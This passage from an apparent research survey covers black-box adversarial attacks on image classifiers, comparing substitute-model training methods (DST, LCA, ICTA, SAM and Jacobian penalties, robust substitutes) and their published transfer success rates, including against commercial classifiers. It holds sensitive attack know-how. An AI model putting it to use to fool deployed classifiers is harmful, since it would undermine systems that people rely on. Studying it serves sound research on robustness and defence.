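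The graph's edges contain no new information about the victim, because the attacker calculates them from outputs the victim has already returned. A substitute that matches every output also matches every distance, so the graph can only change which errors the substitute corrects first. With hard labels, the victim's distances are either 0 or √2, so an edge shows only whether the victim gave two images the same label.

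In the ablation, the choice of distance mattered more than the graph. The table shows the success rate (%) of untargeted PGD attacks when the victim returns probabilities.

| Version | MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 30.82 | 12.40 |
| KL divergence | 48.99 | 21.36 |
| With the graph loss | 59.32 | 24.81 |
| With the adaptive structure | 70.48 | 31.39 |

The graph loss also trains the generator, so some of its gain may come from better images. The last row adds the feature that the method is named after, a small gate that controls whether each block of a residual network runs or is skipped. Each block in such a network adds a correction to its input, and skipping blocks lets the substitute adjust its depth to the victim. The gate produces a larger gain than the graph loss on both datasets, although it changes the network and not the loss.

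### Diffusion pictures with an ordinary loss

*Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* aims to improve the training pictures without adding a loss. Its method, Latent Code Augmentation (LCA), first prompts the image generator Stable Diffusion with the names of the victim's classes. The resulting pictures vary too much. Some are drawings or contain text, and for a few classes the victim recognises fewer than 10% of them.

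LCA therefore queries the victim twice for each image, once with the original and once with a little random noise added, and keeps the image only if the victim's output hardly changes. The idea comes from membership inference, which tries to tell whether an image was in a model's training set. Training tends to place training images well inside their class's region, where noise has little effect on the output. Selecting ten images for each CIFAR-10 class took 389 queries.

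LCA uses Stable Diffusion to convert each selected picture into an internal code. It shifts, rotates or crops the codes, adds noise to them, or mixes two codes from the same class, then uses Stable Diffusion to generate new pictures from the results. The substitute trains on these pictures with cross-entropy and squared error, or with cross-entropy alone when the victim returns only labels.

On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-50 victim and one million queries, untargeted PGD attacks succeeded 97.82% of the time with LCA. The best competitor, a version of MAZE that uses some real images, reached 44.44%. Targeted success was much lower, at 51.63% compared with 24.65%. Suitable images and an ordinary loss were therefore almost enough for untargeted attacks, but about half of the targeted attacks still failed.

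### Points displaced towards other classes

Meng and colleagues developed Inter-Class Topology Alignment (ICTA) for the remaining targeted attacks. They argue that a substitute can match the victim's predictions and still misplace the classes relative to one another, so that a step towards one class on the substitute leads to a different class on the victim.

Like Dynamic Substitute Training, they describe the relations between classes as a graph in the space of outputs. Matching the edges between all pairs of pictures would be too complex, so they create a second point for each picture and match the outputs at both ends. The second point is

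$$x' = x - \varphi\,\nabla_x \ell_S(x, y_{\text{arb}})$$

where y_arb is an arbitrary class other than the correct one, ℓ_S is the substitute's loss for that class, and φ is a random step size. The full loss is

$$L = \lambda_1 D\big(V(x),S(x)\big) + \lambda_2 D\big(V(x'),S(x')\big) + \lambda_3 L_{CE}$$

where D is a distance between outputs and L_CE is an ordinary cross-entropy loss. The weights are 1, 10 and 1, so a given distance counts ten times as much at the displaced point as at the original picture.

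This is similar in form to adversarial substitute training, which also matches outputs at a picture and at an altered copy. They differ mainly in where the copy lies. An attack such as PGD keeps its changes within a small limit and usually stops well inside the class it has reached. ICTA takes one step, uses the whole gradient instead of only its signs, and lets values leave the valid pixel range. Its copies therefore lie at many distances from the picture and in the directions of many classes, including classes that the picture doesn't resemble.

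Matching both ends of a short step also makes the victim's and the substitute's outputs change by the same amount along that direction. This takes one extra query, whereas a full gradient would take thousands. The direction is useful because a targeted attack on the substitute would start the same way.

Meng and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial examples and unrelated clean pictures as the second point. All of them helped, but the one-step points helped most. *Delving into Data* gives some support for using a single step. On MNIST with hard labels, targeted BIM examples succeeded 32.33% of the time when the substitute had trained on FGSM examples and 18.14% when it had trained on PGD examples. The other three attacks also did better after FGSM training, though in one case by less than a percentage point. Wang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the choice of attack during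 training hardly matters.

### The gain in targeted and untargeted attacks

Meng and colleagues compared ICTA with LCA by generating images for both with the LCA strategy and giving both the same query budget. The table gives PGD success rates in per cent at 8/255.

| Dataset and victim | Targeted: LCA | Targeted: ICTA | Untargeted: LCA | Untargeted: ICTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 79.98 | 91.40 | 97.30 | 99.19 |
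| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 51.50 | 74.49 | 96.49 | 99.25 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-19 | 15.45 | 33.41 | 70.58 | 93.39 |

Of the comparisons between published methods here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the loss, because the images come from the same source. On both CIFAR datasets, targeted attacks gain far more than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack can cross any of the victim's boundaries, so a direction that is only roughly right often works. A targeted attack has to reach the region of one particular class out of 10, 100 or 200, depending on the dataset.

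A substitute can be good enough for an untargeted attack but not for a targeted one. Suppose a victim's score for class A is always 1, its score for B is x₁ and its score for C is x₂, so it assigns the point (0, 0) to A. The substitute wrongly calculates B's score as 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. An attacker who wants the victim to predict B moves the point a distance of 2 in the direction that raises the substitute's score for B fastest, to (1.2, 1.6). The victim's scores there are 1, 1.2 and 1.6, so its prediction changes from A to C rather than to B. ICTA would query the victim at points like this during training, and the victim's answer would show that the substitute's direction for B leads to C.

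The difference between the two kinds of attack is also partly a ceiling effect. On CIFAR-10, untargeted success with LCA was already within 2.7 points of 100%. ICTA removed about 70% of the untargeted failures there and 57% of the targeted ones. On TinyImageNet, where both had room to improve, untargeted success rose by 23 points and targeted success by 18, although the targeted rate more than doubled. The new loss helps with direction in general, but on the easier datasets only the targeted tests are hard enough to show it.

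LCA and ICTA also measure the distance between outputs differently. ICTA uses DIST, a measure from knowledge distillation that rewards correlated outputs without requiring them to be equal. Another experiment separates the effect of this change from that of the displaced points, using CIFAR-100's real training images and a ResNet-50 victim. Replacing squared error with DIST raised targeted PGD success from 46.14% to 57.67%, and adding the displaced points raised it to 79.34%. Untargeted success rose from 96.38% to 98.80% and then 99.50%. The displaced points therefore account for about two thirds of the targeted gain, and the choice of distance accounts for the rest.

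Meng and colleagues noticed that the ICTA substitute produced the best attacks even though it was relatively inaccurate at ordinary classification. Across four CIFAR-10 victims, its targeted PGD attacks reached 86% to 97% of the success rate of white-box attacks on the same victims. On TinyImageNet they reached only 47% to 58%, so the substitute still differs considerably from the victim when there are 200 classes.

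With one-step FGSM, adversarial examples computed on the substitute sometimes fooled the victim more often than examples computed on the victim itself. Against GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10, untargeted examples computed on the substitute succeeded 77.73% of the time, compared with 63.84% for those computed on GoogLeNet. Training on distant points may give the substitute a gradient that remains useful over FGSM's single long step.

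### Should generated classes be distinct or similar?

ICTA and adversarial substitute training obtain points near the decision boundary by altering images. A generator could also produce such points directly, but researchers disagree about whether it should.

The generator in *Delving into Data* is trained to keep classes apart. One term of its loss pushes the cosine similarity between the substitute's outputs for pictures of different classes towards zero. With three classes, outputs of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 have a similarity of 0.80. If the substitute gives each picture's class a probability of 0.98 and the other two classes 0.01 each, the similarity falls to 0.02. The term therefore favours pictures that the substitute classifies confidently, which generally lie away from its boundaries. The term raised untargeted success by 7.6 points on MNIST and 5.0 on CIFAR-100, more than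 the adversarial examples did.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*, argue for the reverse. If all the pictures lie far from the boundary, they say, the substitute can't learn how the victim decides between classes. Their generator minimizes

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{BC}\left|\sum_{x}\Big(\max_{i\neq k} z_i(x)-z_k(x)\Big)\right|$$

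where z(x) are the substitute's logits for a generated picture, k is the class requested for it, and BC is the number of pictures. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a value of 4 for a picture of the first class, and logits of 2.1, 2.0 and 0 give 0.1. A cross-entropy term still asks the substitute to recognise the requested class, so the pictures should end up just inside its boundary.

The earlier example with two input values supports this idea, since the useful third query was the point where the largest-margin substitute was undecided. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that moving pictures towards the boundary helped more with hard labels than with probabilities, especially when there were few classes. Only probabilities provide information about the margin at points away from the boundary.

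Their method has two other new parts. The first is a term that spreads the images of each class among its boundaries with all the other classes, which they call diversity within classes. The second is a discriminator that trains the generator to imitate 4,000 real photographs of unrelated subjects, such as places or birds. The table shows the success rates of untargeted attacks, in per cent, against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

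| Training of the generator | Probabilities | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Requested classes only | 18.60 | 10.16 |
| With the discriminator | 28.59 | 24.73 |
| With the discriminator and diversity within classes | 49.70 | 46.26 |
| With the discriminator and similarity between classes | 50.92 | 50.20 |
| All parts | 77.54 | 75.00 |

Similarity between classes helps slightly more than diversity within them, but the two work best together. A generator trained only for similarity could place all its images of a class at one boundary, and the diversity term prevents that.

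However, the ablation doesn't include the diversity between classes that Wang, Yin and colleagues recommend. The claim that similarity is better than that kind of diversity is based on a comparison of complete methods, where Sun and colleagues reach 77.54% and list 42.31% for *Delving into Data*. The 42.31% is Wang and colleagues' published figure, and their method used no real photographs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the similarity term.

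The two terms may help at different stages. If a generator produces nearly the same picture for every class, separating the classes gives the substitute more to learn from. Once the classes are distinct, further separation only makes the pictures easier to classify, and moving them towards the boundary is more useful. *Delving into Data* also adds adversarial examples to its confident pictures, so its substitute also receives queries near the boundary.

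The results for LCA are evidence against simply preferring pictures near the victim's decision boundaries. LCA selects pictures whose classification is stable under noise, which are likely to lie away from those boundaries, and it still reached high untargeted success. ICTA starts with the same kind of picture and adds displaced copies. These results suggest starting with recognisable pictures of each class and supplementing them with queries between the classes, but none of these papers compares that combination with Sun and colleagues' generator using the same pictures and an equal number of queries.

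### When the victim returns only labels

In most of the experiments above, the attacker sees the victim's probabilities. Meng and colleagues repeated the main comparison with hard labels. The table gives the success rate (%) of targeted PGD attacks against ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10: probabilities | CIFAR-10: labels | CIFAR-100: probabilities | CIFAR-100: labels |
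|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Substitute Training | 19.33 | 23.85 | 24.65 | 4.59 |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | 64.05 | 69.25 | 54.78 | 40.17 |
| LCA | 79.98 | 82.18 | 51.50 | 49.85 |
| ICTA | 91.40 | 93.10 | 74.49 | 61.71 |

On CIFAR-10, every method does slightly better when the attacker receives only labels than when it receives probabilities. An attacker with probabilities can discard everything except the top class, so the extra information can't be harmful in itself. The methods must be using it badly, probably because they switch to a different distance between outputs when they have only labels. *DST*'s ablation showed how much the choice of distance can matter.

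With 100 classes, ICTA does considerably worse when the victim returns only hard labels instead of probabilities, and its lead over LCA falls from 23 points to 12. A hard label gives almost no information about the chosen class if the step towards that class is too short to change the victim's prediction.

Two methods from 2025 focus on the images. MetaDFME, the method in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. Its generator learns features that remain useful throughout the attack and then adapts them to the current substitute. This aims to prevent sudden drops in accuracy rather than to improve transfer.

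*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) addresses transfer directly, for an attacker who sees only hard labels, can make few queries and has no real data. Like LCA, it uses a diffusion model to generate varied, high-resolution training images, but it gets them through an API to a model that someone else runs.

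## Making the substitute smoother (from 2021)

An attacker who cannot query the victim, or has run out of queries, can still train the substitute so that its input gradient varies slowly as the image changes. The attacker can measure and improve this smoothness using the substitute alone, whereas gradient similarity also depends on the victim. Much of the research on smoother substitutes started from the puzzling finding that adversarial training, normally a defence, makes a network a better substitute in small amounts but a worse one in large amounts.

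### A little adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for the most damaging change to each training image within a limit r, then trains the network to give the altered image its correct class:

$$L_{\text{AT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\;\ell_S(x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

Setting r to zero gives ordinary training. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared ResNet-50 substitutes trained on ImageNet with different values of r. Each attack used one of 1,000 photographs, a randomly chosen target class and a budget of 16/255. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent for five of the ten victims. ViT and CLIP are transformers, and the other three are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters.

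| Training limit r | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 v2 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 40.0 | 15.3 | 77.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 64.5 | 84.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Attacks on the convolutional victims succeeded most often with a limit of about 0.1. The limit applies to the length of the whole change, with colour values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph, a change of that length moves each value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale, while the attack may move each by up to 16 steps. Training with such a small limit gives a network almost no protection against the attack, but it evidently changes the gradients that the attacker uses.

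The best limit for the substitute depends on the victim. The two transformers were more vulnerable when the substitute was trained with r = 1 than with r = 0.1. When the victims were adversarially trained with r = 3, examples from an ordinary substitute did not transfer, and attacks succeeded more often as the substitute's r increased.

The peak at r = 0.1 also depends on the attack. The attack used for the table raised the target class's logit. When Springer and colleagues instead lowered the cross-entropy for the target class, r = 1 beat r = 0.1 against eight of the ten victims, for example by 69.3% to 59.4% against VGG-16.

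They explain the rise and fall in terms of features, the quantities a network computes in its next-to-last layer. Some features are robust, so a small change to the image hardly affects them, and others are fragile. An ordinary substitute relies on many fragile features, and an attack can fool it by disturbing a few that the victim lacks. After slight adversarial training, the substitute's features overlap more with those of other networks. Strong adversarial training makes the substitute ignore fragile features that ordinary victims use, so the attack no longer disturbs them.

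This account requires the robust and fragile features to be related, because otherwise an attack on robust features would not affect a victim's fragile ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon had proposed in an earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), that many fragile features respond to small parts of larger patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. To test this, they trained a network on adversarial examples labelled with the class the attack had aimed for. The robust features of these pictures pointed to a different class from the label, so only fragile features could help the network learn the labels. They then tested the network on pictures in which only the features of an adversarially trained network were useful.

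On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11.1% accuracy, the network reached 21.8% to 24.4%. This suggests the two kinds of feature overlap. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it reached only 11.1% to 14.3%, so the evidence there is much weaker.

### Smoothness improves while similarity falls

A different explanation comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* measures smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Write σ for this eigenvalue at a training image x. For small r, the most that a change within the limit can add to the loss is approximately bounded by

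$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ell_S(x+\delta,y)-\ell_S(x,y)\;\lesssim\; r\,\|\nabla_x\ell_S(x,y)\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma r^2$$

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, so it tends to make the loss less steep and less curved. Zhang and colleagues consider an image already at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero and only the second term remains. Doubling r then quadruples the penalty on curvature.

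They trained ResNet-18 substitutes on CIFAR-10 with limits from 0.01 to 1, and fine-tuned ResNet-50 substitutes on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with limits from 0.05 to 5. At small limits, the eigenvalue dropped steeply, similarity to the victims fell only a little, and the attack success rate rose. At larger limits, the networks were already so smooth that further training changed the eigenvalue little, but similarity kept falling, which lowered the success rate. The best limit differed between the two datasets and between perturbation budgets.

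Smoothness and similarity together also predicted success across many kinds of training. In a linear regression for each victim and budget, they accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in success on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. Adding the substitute's accuracy and how often the attack fooled the substitute improved the prediction only slightly. All the substitutes for a given dataset had the same network design, so these figures don't show how well the two measures would predict success across designs.

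Smoothness mattered more, relative to similarity, as the attack budget grew. Against a ResNet-50 victim on CIFAR-10, the correlation between similarity and success fell from 0.91 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.54 to 0.75. This fits the geometry, since the direction at the original image is nearly all that matters over a short step, but a direction that starts well may stop being useful over a longer one.

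The formula doesn't explain why adversarial training lowers similarity. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that it moves the substitute's training data away from the victim's. Natural images are thought to fill only a thin region of the space of possible images. Under this hypothesis, a larger r lets more training examples fall outside that region, so the substitute learns from a kind of image that an ordinary victim has never seen. This is compatible with the feature account, since a network trained on different images would probably learn to use different features.

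### Penalties on the input and on the weights

If shifted data are the problem, an attacker could leave the training images alone and add a smoothness penalty to the loss. Zhang and colleagues compared four such regularisers. Input gradient regularisation penalises the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the image:

$$L_{\text{IR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_S(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x\ell_S(x_i,y_i)\|\Big]$$

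When λ equals r, this penalty is the first term of the bound above, so it closely resembles adversarial training with a small perturbation limit, except that the network never trains on altered images.

Input Jacobian regularisation penalises the slopes of the logits instead of the slope of the loss:

$$L_{\text{JR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_S(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x z(x_i)\|_F\Big]$$

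Here z(x) is the list of logits, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. On CIFAR-10, ten logits and 3,072 input values give 30,720 derivatives for each image.

The two penalties are related by the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x\ell_S(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(S_k(x)-\mathbf{1}\{k=y\}\big)\,\nabla_x z_k(x)$$

If all the logit slopes are near zero, the input gradient is too, but the input gradient can also be small when the slopes are large. If there are two classes and the substitute gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the input gradient is 0.1 times the difference between the two logit slopes. At a probability of 0.99, the factor is only 0.01, so the input gradient can shrink to a tenth of its length while the logits stay equally steep. A network can therefore reduce the input-gradient penalty partly by becoming more confident, but this doesn't reduce the Jacobian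 penalty. The difference matters on CIFAR-10, where nearly all the substitutes classified every training image correctly.

The other two regularisers act on the network's weights, θ. Explicit gradient regularisation adds the squared length of the gradient of the average training loss L with respect to the weights:

$$L_{\text{ER}}(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|^2$$

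Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) replaces the loss at the current weights with the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

$$L_{\text{SAM}}(\theta)=\max_{\|\theta'-\theta\|\le\rho}L(\theta')$$

Both favour flat minima, where a slight change to the weights leaves the loss low. Suppose two solutions have zero loss, and moving the weights a distance w raises the loss by w²/2 at one and by 50w² at the other. The ordinary training loss is the same for both, but with ρ = 0.1, the SAM loss is 0.005 for the flat solution and 0.5 for the sharp one.

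Finding the true maximum would be too slow, so SAM approximates it. At each update, it computes the weight gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ along it to raise the loss, and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. Each update needs two gradient computations instead of one.

One reason flatness in the weights might make a network smoother in its input is that the first layer multiplies the image by its weights, so a small change to those weights can have the same effect as a small change to the image. A network that tolerates small weight changes should therefore tolerate some small image changes. Zhang and colleagues found this effect, but it was small and unstable. All four regularisers made the substitutes smoother on the whole, but the two input penalties did so more strongly and consistently, especially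 on CIFAR-10.

### Why SAM and an input penalty complement each other

SAM mainly improves gradient similarity. With a ResNet-18 substitute and a VGG-16 victim on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an average similarity of 0.141. The Jacobian penalty raised it to 0.185, SAM to 0.196, and the two together to 0.219. In the first-order approximation, a single small step would achieve about 22% of the white-box increase in loss with both methods, compared with 14% under ordinary training. The input gradient penalty left similarity almost unchanged, at 0.139.

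An attacker cannot measure how similar a substitute is to an unknown victim, so Zhang and colleagues compared substitutes that had the same architecture but were trained in different ways. Substitutes trained with SAM were more similar than ordinary ones to the networks from every other kind of training. Networks trained with an input penalty or adversarial training closely resembled one another, probably because these methods all act directly on the network's response to the image. Zhang and colleagues combined SAM with input penalties because SAM improves similarity and the penalties improve smoothness.

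It remains unclear why SAM increases similarity. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation they call speculative, based on theoretical work that links SAM to Bayesian learning, which uses a distribution of plausible networks instead of a single one. Attacking a SAM network might therefore resemble attacking the average of many networks. This would help because averaging cancels what is peculiar to one network, as in the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues.

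The table gives their results, in per cent, for PGD with a budget of 8/255. The attacks target ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 on ImageNette. The success rates are averages over substitutes trained from three random starting points.

| Training of the substitute | CIFAR-10: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: untargeted | CIFAR-10: targeted | ImageNette: untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.40 | 79.9 | 39.4 | 28.7 |
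| Adversarial training | 94.30 | 87.8 | 60.7 | 52.1 |
| Input gradient penalty | 92.76 | 96.0 | 70.8 | 62.5 |
| Input Jacobian penalty | 94.46 | 94.1 | 75.2 | 68.5 |
| Explicit gradient regularisation | 92.83 | 94.2 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| SAM | 95.20 | 97.5 | 74.7 | 58.7 |
| SAM and input gradient | 92.72 | 97.6 | 81.8 | 72.5 |
| SAM and Jacobian | 95.16 | 98.6 | 85.5 | 76.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the untargeted rates for the better methods are too close to 100% to separate them clearly. The targeted rates are more informative. SAM with the Jacobian penalty more than doubles the targeted rate of ordinary training. SAM alone and the Jacobian penalty alone differ by half a point, well within the variation of three to four points between training runs.

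Which single method works best depends on the dataset. SAM beat the Jacobian penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10, across four victims and three budgets, but lost all 12 on ImageNette. The cause is hard to identify because the two sets of substitutes differed in design, image size and preparation. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, while the ImageNette ones started as ImageNet classifiers. Combining SAM with the Jacobian penalty worked better than either alone in nearly all cases on both datasets.

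Whether the input gradient penalty helps depends on the perturbation budget. Against DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, it lowered untargeted success from 70.7% to 63.7%. Combining it with SAM reached only 65.4%, while SAM alone reached 88.5%. At 8/255, the penalty alone beat ordinary training, 96.9% to 93.0%. The penalty makes the substitute harder to fool, which may make a small budget less effective. It also does little to increase the substitute's similarity to the victim, which matters most when the budget is small.

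SAM may also help when the substitute is a transformer. Zhang and colleagues computed untargeted examples at 16/255 on two public versions of the same vision transformer and tested them on six convolutional victims. The average success rate was 60.6% for the SAM version and 38.9% for the standard version, although the standard version was more accurate (84.5% versus 80.2%). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAM, because the standard version was pretrained on a larger dataset and then trained with strong augmentation, while the SAM version was trained from scratch without strong augmentation.

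### Augmentation and label smoothing

Augmentation often hurts transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained substitutes with three common kinds and with label smoothing, each at several strengths. Mixup takes a weighted average of two training images and of their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog is labelled in those proportions. CutMix, the cut-and-paste method described earlier, here weights the two images' labels by the area each image occupies. Cutout blanks out part of the image and keeps the label. The table gives results in per cent for the weakest and strongest settings, against the same ResNet-50 victim on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

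| Training of the substitute | Test accuracy: weak, strong | Untargeted: weak, strong | Targeted: weak, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 95.09, 95.79 | 78.7, 63.9 | 35.8, 17.4 |
| Mixup | 95.04, 96.13 | 57.1, 31.3 | 17.0, 6.1 |
| CutMix | 95.45, 95.93 | 46.4, 19.5 | 10.7, 2.8 |
| Label smoothing | 94.84, 94.35 | 47.5, 50.7 | 9.9, 13.5 |

With ordinary training of the substitute, untargeted attacks succeeded 79.9% of the time. The weak setting of mixup lowered this by 23 percentage points, even though it blends images with a probability of only 0.1. Cutout, the only one of the four methods that leaves the labels unchanged, lowered success the least.

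The similarity measurements support the hypothesis about shifted data. Against the VGG-16 victim, similarity fell from 0.141 to 0.103 with Cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, 0.036 with CutMix and 0.035 with mixup. Changing the labels apparently alters the gradient more than changing the images does. Label smoothing also made the substitutes smoother, but this did not make up for the lost similarity.

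This agrees with the experiments of Yang, Xiao and Yu, in which CutMix helped when a teacher labelled the mixed images, but not when the labels were mixed in proportion to area. Label smoothing trains every wrong class towards the same probability, which may erase the differences that show which boundaries are near.

On CIFAR-10, the two most accurate substitutes, trained with strong mixup and strong CutMix, had the lowest success rates, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best augmentations for generalisation were the worst for transfer. However, strong Cutout produced the third most accurate substitute, which still transferred better than any trained with mixup, CutMix or label smoothing, and SAM improved both accuracy and transfer. For this victim and budget, they found a correlation of −0.05 between accuracy and success. Accuracy is a poor guide to transfer among substitutes that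 have learned the task well, but higher accuracy isn't harmful in itself.

They also measure generalisation by the gap between training and test accuracy, which is less useful here. The substitute trained with strong CutMix on ImageNette scored 82.46% on training images and 97.73% on test images, a gap of −15.27 points. The training images were presumably the ones CutMix had pasted together, so the gap mainly reflects how hard these were to classify.

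In 2022, Yilin Wang and Farzan Farnia argued instead that substitutes that generalise better also produce more transferable examples. According to Zhang and colleagues, Wang and Farnia used spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, and found that it improved both generalisation and transfer. But the product of those limits also restricts how steep the whole network can be, much as the Jacobian penalty does. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the better transfer to smoothness. Their explanation covers more of the evidence because it allows for mixup, which improves generalisation but damages transfer.

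### From true labels to the victim's answers

The substitutes in these experiments were trained on the true labels, mostly from the same datasets as their victims. The results therefore apply most directly to an attacker who has the data but cannot query the victim. The same penalties may also help a substitute trained on the victim's outputs, but these experiments did not test that.

There are some reasons to expect it. The penalties involve only the substitute's own gradients, so an attacker can add them to a label-matching loss without more queries. Many substitutes can fit a few labels, and in the example with two input values, choosing the one with the largest margin helped even though it added no information about the victim. The benefit also doesn't seem to depend on sharing the victim's training images, since regularisation helped the digit substitutes of Demontis and colleagues,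 which were trained on different images from the same source.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their ImageNette examples on three commercial classifiers, whose makers presumably used other training data. At 8/255, untargeted success against Alibaba's classifier was 18.6% with the ordinary substitute, 48.0% with SAM and the Jacobian penalty, and 55.8% with SAM and the input gradient penalty. Mixup again did worse than ordinary training, at 12.4%. Against Amazon's classifier, all the methods scored between 7.8% and 11.4%, a range too narrow to rank them with much confidence.

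Ideally, a substitute would be an exact copy of the victim, including any roughness in the victim's loss. A smoothness penalty works against this, so it should help most when the attacker has made few queries to the victim, and could become a handicap as the number grows.

Adversarial training conflicts with imitation more directly, because it keeps the original label for the altered image. *Delving into Data* instead uses the victim's label for the altered image in its adversarial substitute training. If the victim changes its prediction, the two methods train the substitute toward different labels for the same image. A direct test of the penalties would train one substitute with them and one without, on the same queried images and victim answers.

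### Later comparisons of robust and ordinary substitutes

Two later studies have conflicting results on whether robust networks make good substitutes. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 network designs on ImageNet, changing each colour value by at most 2/255. They computed untargeted adversarial examples, with a limit of 16/255, on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small networks, and tested the examples on both versions of eight larger ones. The adversarially trained substitutes did better on average against both kinds of victim.

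In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks on published models. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of such classifiers. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Attackers did best in these tests when the substitute and victim were either both defended or both undefended.

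The table gives both sets of results as the average drop in the victims' accuracy, in percentage points. For Fenaux and colleagues, the last column gives the range across three defended substitutes with different levels of robustness.

| Study and victims | Ordinary substitutes | Robust substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ordinary | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| Awad and colleagues, adversarially trained | 16.2 | 51.2 |
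| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 14.7–22.2 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2–9.0 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 5.4–8.2 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4–4.4 |

The two studies agree that robust substitutes work better than ordinary ones against robust victims. Awad and colleagues call the attack of one adversarially trained network on another the strongest case, because it leaves the victims with only 13.16% accuracy. But those victims start about 14 points lower than ordinary victims, and the same substitutes reduce the accuracy of both by the same number of points.

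The two studies disagree about ordinary victims, against which robust substitutes gain about 6 points in one study and lose at least 25 in the other. The size of the attack budget relative to the strength of the defence probably explains much of this difference. Awad and colleagues attacked with eight times the budget used in their adversarial training, and at 5/255 their adversarially trained DenseNet-121 already classified only 8.14% of images correctly under a direct attack. Fenaux and colleagues used the budgets at which RobustBench tests its defences. The defended substitutes often withstand attacks of that size, so the perturbation may not fool even the substitute.

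Their results for LGV are consistent with this. LGV first continues to train the substitute in the ordinary way. With the most robust CIFAR-10 substitute, it raised the undefended victims' error rate to 95.48%, while none of the other eight attacks raised it above 33%. Fenaux and colleagues believe the extra training removes some of the substitute's robustness.

Adversarial training at 2/255 is strong by the standard of Springer and colleagues. Changing every value in a photograph by that much produces a total change of length about 3, while their best limit for convolutional victims was 0.1. Awad and colleagues compared only this one strength with no adversarial training, so a weaker setting might have worked even better. Adversarial training also had no advantage over ordinary training in five of their 32 pairings of a substitute with an ordinarily trained victim, mostly pairings of related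 designs such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. The attacker gains less from a robust substitute when the two networks are already similar.

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether a substitute's degree of robustness matters. They ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a direct attack, chose one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each one as a substitute to attack the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between a substitute's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. But ten substitutes are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. All ten were also defended, so the experiment didn't test the change from no robustness to a little, where the earlier studies had found the gain.

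An attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained may therefore do better with a penalty than with a fixed amount of adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 substitutes on adversarially trained VGG-16 victims on CIFAR-10. When the victim's limit was 0.01, untargeted success was 51.33% with an ordinary substitute, 76.96% with one trained in the same way as the victim, and 89.23% with one trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty. At a limit of 0.05, the three rates were 22.49%, 69.56% and 47.11%. The Jacobian combination did worse than the adversarially trained substitute against this more robust victim, but they report that one of the two SAM combinations was still the best, which must be the one with the input gradient penalty.

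## Training for a range of possible victims (from 2021)

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's training has no particular network to imitate. From 2021, several groups therefore aimed to fool any victim the attacker might plausibly meet, rather than copy a single one. Of the four methods described here, only the Simulator queries the victim.

### Transfer as generalisation over models

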